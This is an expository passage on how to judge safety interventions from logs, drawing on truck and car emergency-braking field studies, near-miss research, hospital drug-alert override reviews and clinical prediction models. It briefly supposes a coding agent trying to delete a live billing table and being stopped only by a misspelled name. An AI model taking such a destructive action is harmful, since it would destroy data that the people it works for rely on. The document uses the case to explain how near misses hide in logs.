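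The number of safeguards that remained is also informative, especially over many events. Suppose three checks stand between a coding agent and a database, and the company believes each one misses 10% of dangerous commands, independently of the others. Of 1,000 dangerous commands, 10 should then reach the last check, which should stop 9 and let 1 through. If the last check stopped 60 instead, the earlier checks are missing far more than the company believed. And if the last check does miss 10%, about 7 commands got through. Each of the 60 stops was a success for the last check, but together they are evidence that the system is weaker than its designers thought.

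### Measuring closeness

Traffic researchers often measure how close two vehicles came to crashing by time to collision, the time they would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. When one vehicle follows another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a truck travelling at 25 metres a second is 25 metres behind a car travelling at 15 metres a second, the truck gains 10 metres every second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds.

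Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, uses a version that also works when vehicles approach at an angle. If $D$ is the distance between the nearest points of the two vehicles and $D'$ is the rate at which that distance changes, then

$$\text{time to collision} = -\frac{D}{D'}.$$

The formula applies only while the distance is shrinking, which makes $D'$ negative. Zhou classifies each simulated scenario by the lowest value it reaches. A value of zero is a crash, up to 0.5 seconds is a near-crash, up to 1 second is high risk, up to 2 seconds is risk, and above 2 seconds is "risk-free".

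Truck makers use a different threshold. Svenson, Grove and colleagues report in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance* that two collision-avoidance systems for trucks sounded their urgent impact alert at around 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. A driver who heard the alert at 2.4 seconds and braked at once might never have fallen below 2 seconds, and Zhou's scale would class the whole event as risk-free. The difference is reasonable, since Zhou was testing an automated car and an alert has to leave a truck driver time to react, but it shows that a threshold chosen for one purpose can't simply be carried over to another. It also shows that the measure describes the margin left after an intervention, so when an alert works well, the near miss it prevented doesn't appear in the record.

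Time to collision also ignores how hard a crash would be to avoid and how bad it would be. A truck closing at 20 metres a second on a car 40 metres ahead has 2 seconds. So does a truck closing at 2 metres a second on a car 4 metres ahead. If the car holds its speed and the truck brakes immediately, the deceleration it needs is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap:

$$\frac{20^2}{2 \times 40} = 5 \text{ m/s}^2, \qquad \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

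The first truck has to brake hard to avoid a severe crash, while the second barely has to brake to avoid a bump. A truck driving 5 metres behind a car at the same speed on a motorway has no defined time to collision, because the gap isn't shrinking, even though following that closely is dangerous.

### Can near misses predict accidents?

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed a ratio in 1931 that safety managers still quote. He estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird proposed a different ratio of 600 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury.

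If near misses and serious injuries occurred in a fixed ratio, a factory could use the near misses to measure its safety. A factory that averages one serious injury a year cannot tell within a year whether a new rule has halved the danger. If it also records 300 near misses a year, a fall to 150 would be unmistakable, and the fixed ratio would let the factory assume that the risk of serious injury had halved too.

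That assumption holds only if the common events and the rare ones share causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people. Slips and cuts have little to do with the overfilled tower of flammable liquid that led to the explosion, so a low injury rate was poor evidence that the tower was safe. Near-miss counts also depend on who reports them. If staff keep quiet because they fear blame, a factory's count can fall by half.

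Near-crash counts are also harder to use for judging interventions, because a good intervention changes the ratio of near-crashes to crashes. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes and 1,000 near-crashes a year, then fits brakes that turn 8 of the crashes into near-crashes. It now has 2 crashes and 1,008 near-crashes. A manager who estimated crashes from near-crashes using the old ratio of 100 to 1 would expect about 10 crashes and conclude that the brakes had achieved nothing.

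Near misses remain useful within a narrow class of events, such as rear-end conflicts at motorway speed in one type of truck. But the operator then has to measure how often those events end in a crash, with and without the intervention, instead of using a ratio from elsewhere.

### How reviewers classified 264 automatic brakings

The best-documented attempt to judge emergency braking event by event is *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016), which recorded 150 American trucks from seven companies on their normal routes between 2013 and 2015. Each truck had a collision-avoidance system from one of two makers, which the report calls Company A and Company B. The systems could brake automatically for a moving vehicle ahead but not for a stationary object. A recorder behind the windscreen filmed the road ahead and the driver's face, and stored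 data from the truck.

The systems produced about 885,000 alerts and brakings. Reviewers examined 6,000 of them on video, including all 264 automatic brakings, and sorted the brakings into three groups. A braking belonged to a safety-critical event if there was a crash, a near-crash that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, a conflict that left more time for avoiding action, or an unintentional lane departure. If there was no such event, the braking was "advisory" when the radar was following a real vehicle in the truck's path, and false when it was following something irrelevant, such as a road sign or a car in another lane.

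| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakings | 234 | 30 |
| Safety-critical event | 31% | 60% |
| Advisory | 68% | 13% |
| False | 0.4% | 27% |
| Brakings per 1,000 hours: safety-critical | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Brakings per 1,000 hours: advisory | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Brakings per 1,000 hours: false | 0.03 | 0.7 |

Based on the report's totals of 38,605 hours of driving for Company A and 11,758 for Company B, both systems braked in critical events about equally often per hour. The percentages make Company B look twice as good at reacting to real emergencies because Company A's system also braked in many situations that weren't yet critical, which lowered its percentage. The figures don't include emergencies in which a system failed to react, because reviewers looked only at events with an alert or braking.

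The figures for Company B are based on only 30 brakings. Eight were false, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is 14% to 44%. For Company A, a single driver accounted for 64 of the 234 brakings. The report doesn't break down that driver's events by group, so the advisory share among the other drivers could be anywhere from 56% (if all 64 were advisory) to 94% (if none were).

#### What "advisory" means

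Svenson and colleagues reject reading Company A's 68% as the share of needless brakings. In their account, an advisory event is one where the driver did not yet have to react, and whether the system should have reacted depends on timing. An earlier or milder warning might have served the driver better. A safety-critical event does not prove that the response was right, either. If the system gave only a gentle following-distance alert just before an emergency, a more urgent response may have been appropriate. They call the appropriateness of any particular activation "subjective and unique to the situation at hand".

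In the terms used earlier, false brakings had an invalid trigger and advisory brakings had a valid one. Neither label shows whether the braking was justified or necessary. An advisory braking may have been justified if the gap was closing quickly, and a braking in a critical event may have been unnecessary if the driver was about to brake anyway. The latter is a serious possibility here, because drivers were looking at the road ahead in 97% of the critical brakings, 99% of those brakings followed at least one alert, and in many of the events that weren't false the driver was already braking when an alert or the automatic brakes came on.

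The definitions also let the braking affect its own label. Svenson and colleagues describe the test as whether a critical event took place just before the activation, while Grove and colleagues define the group by whether a crash, near-crash or conflict followed it. Under the second definition, braking early enough to stop a conflict from developing is labelled "advisory", while braking late in the same situation is labelled "safety-critical". Some of Company A's advisory brakings could have prevented conflicts in this way, but the video can't show how many did.

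False brakings have the opposite problem. Reviewers could call a braking false only if there was no conflict, so a truck that braked for a bridge and caused a near-crash would have gone into the safety-critical group. The cameras also faced forwards and towards the driver, so the video would probably not have shown a car behind the truck having to swerve.

The false brakings the reviewers found were mild. Company B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average and slowed the truck by about 3 miles an hour, which includes some braking by drivers. In the other groups, the average braking lasted 0.8 to 1.9 seconds and reduced speed by 6 to 11 miles an hour.

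The designers avoided a lot of needless braking by having the systems brake only for moving vehicles. Of the 454 warnings about stationary objects in the sample, 442 were false, commonly caused by bridges, overhead signs and guardrails on bends. None preceded a critical event. At the average rates in the study, a truck that braked for every one of these detections would have braked needlessly about once every 4 hours with Company A's system and once every 15 hours with Company B's.

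#### Mild events and severe ones had different causes

The study also gives a reason to distrust fixed ratios. In critical events, the alerts and brakings mostly followed an action by the vehicle ahead, such as braking, turning or merging. In advisory events, the truck driver was usually overtaking, changing lanes or following too closely. Training drivers to keep a longer distance could therefore cut a company's advisory events sharply while changing the number of critical ones much less.

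The trucks covered more than 3 million miles without a rear-end crash of the kind the systems were meant to prevent. This is weak evidence that the systems worked, because the true rate could still be as high as about one crash per million miles, and the study had no comparison group of trucks without the systems.

### Unneeded braking in cars and robotaxis

Researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors later studied more cars, but had less information about each event. Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018), in *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, collected a year of data from 1,021 Cadillacs that travelled nearly 12 million miles. The cars could brake by themselves and could also add force when the driver braked in a panic. One feature or the other came on about once per 10,000 miles, and neither ever came on in 44% of the cars.

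More than half of these events took place at 10 miles an hour or less and lasted no longer than 0.08 seconds, so the driver may have noticed only a light on the windscreen. Even among the longer events at higher speeds, automatic braking alone reduced speed by an average of only 0.5 miles an hour. Ten events in which both features worked together accounted for 19% of the total speed reduction in this group. A count that weights every event equally is therefore of very little use for judging which events were beneficial or a nuisance.

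Without video, the researchers had to find unneeded braking indirectly, by looking for places where cars braked repeatedly, since something like a steel plate in the road could cause false detections each time. They found 55 places with repeat events, but 89% of the cases were at low speed, generally in driveways and car parks, and no two cars braked at the same place. They concluded that such locations were not a significant problem. But the absence of shared locations is weak evidence, because about a thousand cars spread over 46 states seldom pass the same spot. The method would also miss a car that braked once for a shadow and never drove that way again.

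Crash records measured the effect of the whole system more directly. The cars in the study had two frontal crashes severe enough to trigger an automatic call for help. A rough comparison with an older study of cars without automatic braking suggested there should have been 11. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the older study had different cars and drivers. In a larger comparison of the same models with and without the system, equipped cars had 17% fewer severe crashes of all kinds. This estimate is more believable than the first, though buyers who paid for the system may already have been more careful drivers.

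Unneeded braking mainly endangers whoever is behind. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them. Zoox recalled the software the following year. A log that covered only the road ahead of each vehicle would show two hard stops and no collision.

### Why people take near misses for successes

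Someone still has to read these records, and people tend to find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley tested this by asking students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the outcome varied between success, near miss and failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), which Tinsley and Dillon later wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the manager as skipping an investigation of a possible design flaw under time pressure. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a fault, and the spacecraft survives only because of where the sun happens to be. Participants rated this manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and both much higher than the one who lost the spacecraft.

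This goes beyond ordinary outcome bias. The near-miss version contained evidence that the flaw was real and that skipping the investigation had been a mistake, yet participants mostly didn't mark the manager down for it.

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a severe sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same failure data, but the near-miss group also read a paragraph about earlier drives that had gone through storms without damage. According to the 2011 article, three quarters of the near-miss group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the other group.

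A run of safe drives is some reason to think that the risk is lower than 40% per storm, because at that risk a rover would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the drivers were sensibly responding to this evidence. They found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If the participants had been learning from the data, that estimate should have changed first.

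The researchers then moved from space missions to hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, argue that when a storm weakens or turns away, the people it spared can become less willing to protect themselves from the next one. How people describe the escape to themselves seems to matter a great deal. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later work on this by the same three researchers. People who see near misses as "disasters that did not occur" take more risks afterwards, and seeing them as "disasters that almost happened" counters the effect.

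Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes resilient near misses from vulnerable ones. A tree that falls beside a house suggests resilience if it leaves no mark and vulnerability if it crushes the neighbour's car, although the danger to the house was the same. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about an earlier near miss with no damage were less likely to take protective measures than people who read about one with visible damage, or about no near miss at all. Reading about the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

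Most of this evidence comes from people responding to invented scenarios. Dillon cites a study of real storms that had a less worrying result. In 1996, some South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions.

Anyone judging interventions needs to recognize that either label can be true or false. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, describes the labels, good prevention and "dumb luck", more as ways of seeing an event than as kinds of event. In the experiments, luck had saved the spacecraft, so people were wrong to feel reassured. When an emergency brake stops a truck with plenty of room, reassurance may be correct, and treating the event as a narrow escape would lead the operator to fix something that works.

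AIHA also observes that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. This mistake is easy to make when reading a log. If a coding agent tries to delete the live billing table but misspells its name, the entry will probably contain the command and an error message that no such table exists, which looks like a harmless typing error. To recognise a near miss, a reader would also need to know that the table the agent meant to delete was in use and that nothing except the misspelling would have stopped the deletion.

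## Evidence from hospital alerts and overrides

Hospital records contain much of the information that a log alone lacks. When prescribing software warns a doctor about a drug, the hospital also has the patient's laboratory results, diagnoses and later orders, so reviewers can check afterwards whether the warning made sense. Researchers have also tested some alerts in randomised trials, which measure how the alerts affected patients.

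Hospitals most often have data on the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians disregard. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A rate of 90% could mean that the software gives bad advice or that doctors ignore good advice. The studies don't establish which is more common, because the share of overrides that their reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

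### Judging the alert and the response separately

Allison McCoy, a medical informatics researcher, and colleagues at Vanderbilt University developed a framework that separates the two explanations. Reviewers first decide whether the alert was appropriate for the patient, then whether the clinician responded appropriately, which gives four possible results.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
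|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | Success: the clinician acts on a sound warning | Non-adherence: the clinician disregards a sound warning |
| Inappropriate alert | Justified override: the clinician proceeds despite a warning that doesn't fit the patient | Unintended harm: the clinician follows a bad warning |

In the framework, "unintended harm" means that a bad alert led to a wrong decision, even if the patient was unharmed. An alert is appropriate, roughly, if its trigger was valid, and a response is appropriate, roughly, if it was justified. The framework doesn't cover whether the alert was necessary.

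*Achieving Medication Safety During Acute Kidney Injury* (McCoy, 2010) reports a review of alerts at Vanderbilt's hospital. The software warned doctors when a patient's creatinine rose sharply while the patient was on a drug that can damage the kidneys or accumulate to toxic levels. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two kidney specialists reviewed 487 alerts, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 391 alerts (80%) appropriate and 82 responses (17%) inappropriate. Only 8 of those 82 responses followed an inappropriate alert. The specialists usually judged an alert inappropriate because kidney function had hardly changed, the rise was temporary, or the doctor had already reduced the dose.

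The doctors initially deferred 67% of the alerts but eventually changed or stopped the drug in 80% of cases, typically after about a day. A log of only their first clicks would have recorded most of the alerts as overridden.

Doctors may also change a drug after an alert for reasons unrelated to it. They changed or stopped the drug after 77 of the 96 inappropriate alerts, and the reviewers objected to only 8 of the responses in that group, which suggests that the doctors often had other good reasons. McCoy also reports that when creatinine rose in patients on the most toxic drugs, doctors changed or stopped the drug in 40% of cases before the hospital introduced the alerts and in 61% afterwards. If nothing else changed between the two periods, about two thirds of the changes that followed an alert would have happened anyway, though perhaps later, since doctors acted 18 hours sooner with the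 alerts. The framework counts all of these changes as successes if the alert and response were sound, so its success rate can be much higher than the share of alerts that were necessary.

The label "inappropriate response" has a similar limit. McCoy ran a randomised trial in which a pharmacist checked on patients with kidney injury every day and advised their doctors. If 17% of responses were wrong, the pharmacist should have had errors to correct. But the trial found no significant change in how quickly doctors adjusted the drugs or how many patients the drugs harmed. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, or the responses that specialists judged inappropriate may seldom have affected patients.

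### The Seoul emergency department

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) applied the framework to the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The department's software displayed a line of text when an order broke a general rule, such as a maximum dose, and the doctor could continue without clicking anything. The researchers picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode and drew 382 cases from them, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then reviewed the patients' records.

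| | Vanderbilt (487 alerts) | Seoul (382 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert, appropriate response | 317 (65%) | 13 (3.4%) |
| Appropriate alert, inappropriate response | 74 (15%) | 15 (3.9%) |
| Inappropriate alert, appropriate response | 88 (18%) | 340 (89%) |
| Inappropriate alert, inappropriate response | 8 (1.6%) | 8 (2.1%) |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 (1.6%) |

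In Seoul, only 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate, while 92.4% of the doctors' responses were. A doctor who ignored every alert would have scored slightly higher, at 92.7%, by being right about all 354 inappropriate ones. The 28 appropriate alerts are a better test of judgement, and the doctors responded wrongly to 15 of them. Park and colleagues followed the cases only as far as the prescription, so it isn't known whether any patients were harmed.

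Differences between the systems partly explain the gap between 7% appropriate alerts in Seoul and 80% at Vanderbilt. Vanderbilt's software reacted to a change in the patient's own blood, whereas Park and colleagues blame Seoul's result on rules that ignored the individual patient. The studies also measured different things. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so 7.3% isn't an estimate for all of the hospital's alerts. They also counted an alert as appropriate only if it had actually helped the doctor, a stricter test than Vanderbilt's.

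The reviewers also disagreed with each other a good deal. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and would be 1 if they always agreed, was 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. The Vanderbilt reviewers reached 0.46 and 0.37. In both hospitals, the reviewers agreed less on what the doctor should have done than on whether the alert was right. This is understandable in Seoul, where the software never prompted doctors for a reason when they overrode an alert, so the reviewers had to infer it from the patient's record. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported much higher kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97, but their reviewers could compare a doctor's stated reason with a list of acceptable ones.

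### What the log counted as acceptance

The Seoul review found no sign that doctors accepted the good alerts and overrode the bad ones. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 14 of 200 (7%) were appropriate, compared with 14 of 182 (7.7%) of those logged as accepted. With samples of this size, the review could have missed a difference of about five percentage points, but a manager with access only to the log clearly could not have relied on its label to judge whether an alert was appropriate.

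Part of the explanation is that most of the "accepted" alerts were overrides. The log recorded an acceptance whenever a doctor removed the order after an alert, but when Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had then entered the same prescription again. They counted an alert as overridden if the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. By that definition, doctors overrode 355 alerts (92.9%). The log had marked only 200 alerts as overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts (85%) were overrides too.

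An earlier study of the same hospital relied on the log and reported an override rate of 61.9%. Park and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the difference besides the new definition: they had deliberately chosen frequently overridden alerts, and the hospital had switched to another company's database of drug rules. But the new definition alone could account for the whole difference. If doctors in the earlier study had also reversed 85% of their apparent acceptances, its override rate would have been about 94%.

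The 48-hour rule can err in the other direction. A doctor who removes a drug because of an alert, checks the patient's kidney function and orders the drug again an hour later has made good use of the warning, but the rule counts this as an override.

In other cases, an override reflects who received the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a review of about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The reviewers excluded drug interaction and allergy warnings, and counted an override whenever the user took no action. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent was a reminder that nobody had verified which medicines the patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. Such a reminder can be correct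 but reach someone who is busy with something else.

Another Mayo alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic, but bedside nurses at the hospital with most of the overrides thought that monitoring infection control wasn't their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to the infection control staff, the group it was originally designed for.

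### A block that was hard to override

If doctors disregard an important warning, a hospital can make it harder to disregard. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with a warning against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considers this one of very few drug interactions that have proved to matter.

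The trial began in August 2006 and randomly divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. In one group, when a clinician tried to order both drugs for a patient, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". The other group kept the hospital's usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group.

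After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the group with the block had got a drug late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none came to harm. The researchers still regarded the delays as clinically important because these patients had needed treatment at once. Both can be true, since a delay can endanger a patient who turns out to be fine.

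The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem. If a clinician was blocked, gave up and got the drug to the patient a day later, that counted as the desired response, so the delays were probably among the 57.2%. The ten-minute limit also favors the software far more than Seoul's 48-hour rule, under which some of the 111 desired responses might have counted as overrides.

It is hard to say whether stopping was the right decision. Compared with the usual procedure, the block led to the desired response in about 85 more cases but caused four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled and how badly, which we can't tell from a count of orders.

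The same ethics board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously effective that leaving half of the clinicians without it would be unethical. If the hospital had installed the block for everyone on that reasoning, it might have taken much longer to notice the delays. According to Penn Medicine, the hospital afterwards relied on a call from a pharmacist, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

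### How a successful warning comes to look false

Alerts that predict an event can be easier to judge than alerts about prescriptions, because the hospital can wait and see whether the event occurs, but this works only if nobody acts on the alert. Suppose software flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate and that, without treatment, 40 of them would. Their doctors treat them, and the treatment prevents 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. The log then shows 100 alerts and 10 patients who deteriorated. The software's precision, the share of its alerts followed by the predicted event, appears to be 10%, although it would have been 40% if the doctors had done nothing. If the treatment had worked for all 40, every alert would look false.

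The log also makes the software seem to miss a larger share of cases than it does. Suppose the software did not flag another 900 patients, and 20 of them deteriorated. Without treatment, 60 patients would have deteriorated in total, and the software flagged 40 of them, or 67%. The log records only 30 patients who deteriorated, of whom the software flagged 10, or 33%.

Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model. In the example, where the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", treatment lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.62.

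The effect can be much larger in real patients. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of software that reads electrical traces of the heart and warns doctors about high-risk patients. Among patients with high-risk traces, 2.4% died of heart problems in the group without alerts and 0.2% in the group with them. A hospital that had only the alert group's log would see one such death for every 500 high-risk patients and might conclude that the software warned doctors far too often, when the risk without alerts was about one in 42. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval that runs from almost no deaths in the alert group to a little over half the rate in the other group. Even if the true effect were at the weaker end of that interval, the log would make the software look considerably worse than it was.

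In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) state the general rule that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They also warn that refitting the model to recent data may not be the best response.

Suppose the software in the example sends an alert when it puts a patient's risk above 20%. Engineers notice the alerts' poor precision and retrain the model on the latest records, in which only 10% of patients like the 100 deteriorated. The new model puts such patients' risk at 10%, so it stops flagging them. Without the alerts, their doctors stop giving the treatment, and 40 of the next 100 patients deteriorate instead of 10. Stripe's retrained fraud model failed in the same way.

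Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and the University of Michigan simulated the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged (HealthDay, 2023). The university's summary, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, concludes that hospitals need to track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

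### Predicting what would happen without treatment

Lenert and colleagues propose including treatments in the model alongside the patient's condition. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues reply in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* that this is not enough. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so treated patients may do worse, and a model that includes treatment as just another predictor may make it look harmful. Treatment and condition also affect each other over time. Low blood pressure leads the doctor to give fluids, the fluids raise the pressure, and the new reading influences the next treatment. Blood pressure is then both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment, and standard regression can't separate the two.

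Sperrin and colleagues want the model to estimate a patient's risk "if we do not intervene", and then the risk under each available treatment. For the 100 flagged patients, those estimates would be 40% without treatment and 10% with it. The doctor learns that the patient is in danger and that the treatment would help, and the first estimate doesn't fall as more doctors act on it. The 40% is a counterfactual outcome, averaged over similar patients. The hospital needs records of comparable untreated patients to estimate it, and these become scarce once an alert works well. Randomised withholding is one way to keep collecting them.

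van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can also look better because it does harm. They imagine a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, and so reserves the treatment for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they now die even sooner. The gap between the two groups widens, and the model predicts survival at least as well as before.

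A change in AUROC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how doctors treated patients before the model arrived. The simplest case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse has two groups of patients, and doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. If the model predicts a bad outcome and doctors now treat only the high-risk group, the possibilities are as follows.

| Earlier practice | If the AUROC falls | If the AUROC rises |
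|---|---|---|
| Doctors treated no one | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | The model did harm | The model helped |

The first row is the case of the 100 flagged patients, where treatment makes the high-risk group safer and so harder to tell from the rest. In the second row, the low-risk group's care changes. If those patients do worse without treatment, they become more like the high-risk group, and the AUROC falls. Real hospitals seldom treated all or none of their patients, so the table is a warning rather than a test they could apply.

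Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed anyone's outcome. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a 40% risk go on to have the event. A hospital that required its alerts to stay well calibrated would therefore withdraw the alert that saves 30 patients in 100 and keep alerts that have no effect on outcomes.

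### When the alert comes after the doctor

An alert can also look more useful than it is if it fires after the doctor has already recognised the problem. This matters for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because patients do better with early treatment. The Epic sepsis model, from a company that sells medical records software, is one of the most widely used sepsis alerts in American hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, based partly on whether the patient is on antibiotics, which is often a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection.

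Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay and calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later predictions each time. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

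| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of a doctor's suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC of 0.87 matters little in practice, because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The AUROC of 0.62 is a less fair test of prediction than it looks, because in 84.8% of sepsis cases a doctor had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Many of the correct predictions were therefore for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Without those predictions, the AUROC was no better than chance. Of the patients flagged before any doctor acted, 5% developed sepsis, which is about the rate among all patients.

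Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar facts, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop therefore came from having less data, and roughly 0.06 from no longer being able to take cues from doctors.

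The use of each patient's highest score may also have contributed. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), point out that a longer stay gives more chances of a high score by luck. At Michigan, patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while patients without it typically stayed for 86. If the highest score came from days of predictions for patients without sepsis and only hours for patients with it, the AUROC could fall below 0.5 even though the score carries some information. When Do and colleagues tested their own sepsis model on intensive care patients in Berlin, matching the length of the observation periods raised the AUROC calculated from highest scores. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they counted only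 one, made a fixed number of hours before the onset of sepsis.

A test order is also an imperfect sign that doctors suspect sepsis. A lactate test was the earliest sign in almost half of the cases, and doctors may order one without suspecting sepsis. And if an early alert led to treatment that prevented sepsis, the alert would count as a false alarm under Kamran and colleagues' method. They doubt that this affected the result much, because an earlier study that left out patients eligible for alerts found similar accuracy.

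### Trials of alerts in use

Researchers can test whether an alert helps patients by randomly assigning some hospital wards to use it, which chart review and measures of accuracy cannot show. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues did this in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, testing software that estimates hourly how likely a patient is to deteriorate. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the software and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. AMIA, an association for medical informatics, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The raw rate was 42% lower, so AMIA's figure presumably adjusts for differences between the units.

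This result complicates the lesson of the sepsis model, because CONCERN also relies on what staff already suspect. It calculates its score from how often and when nurses check on a patient, since nurses check more often when they are worried, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. If Kamran and colleagues' test excluded every prediction made after a nurse became worried, almost none of CONCERN's predictions would remain. But whether an alert adds information depends on who receives it. A doctor may not know that a nurse is worried, and CONCERN makes that worry visible to the whole team.

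The trial can't show whether other hospitals would do as well. The physician Peter Liu, who reviewed the study for other doctors, hopes to use such a system but advises hospitals to expand their intensive care units first.

A second large trial, SCREEN, tested a much simpler sepsis alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and about 60,000 adults from 2019 to 2021. The software alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient met two of three warning criteria, and the researchers chose at random when each ward would start receiving alerts. Until then, the software calculated the alerts but hid them from staff, according to Critical Care Reviews. The hidden alerts solve the problem of the 100 flagged patients by showing what happens to such patients when nobody is warned.

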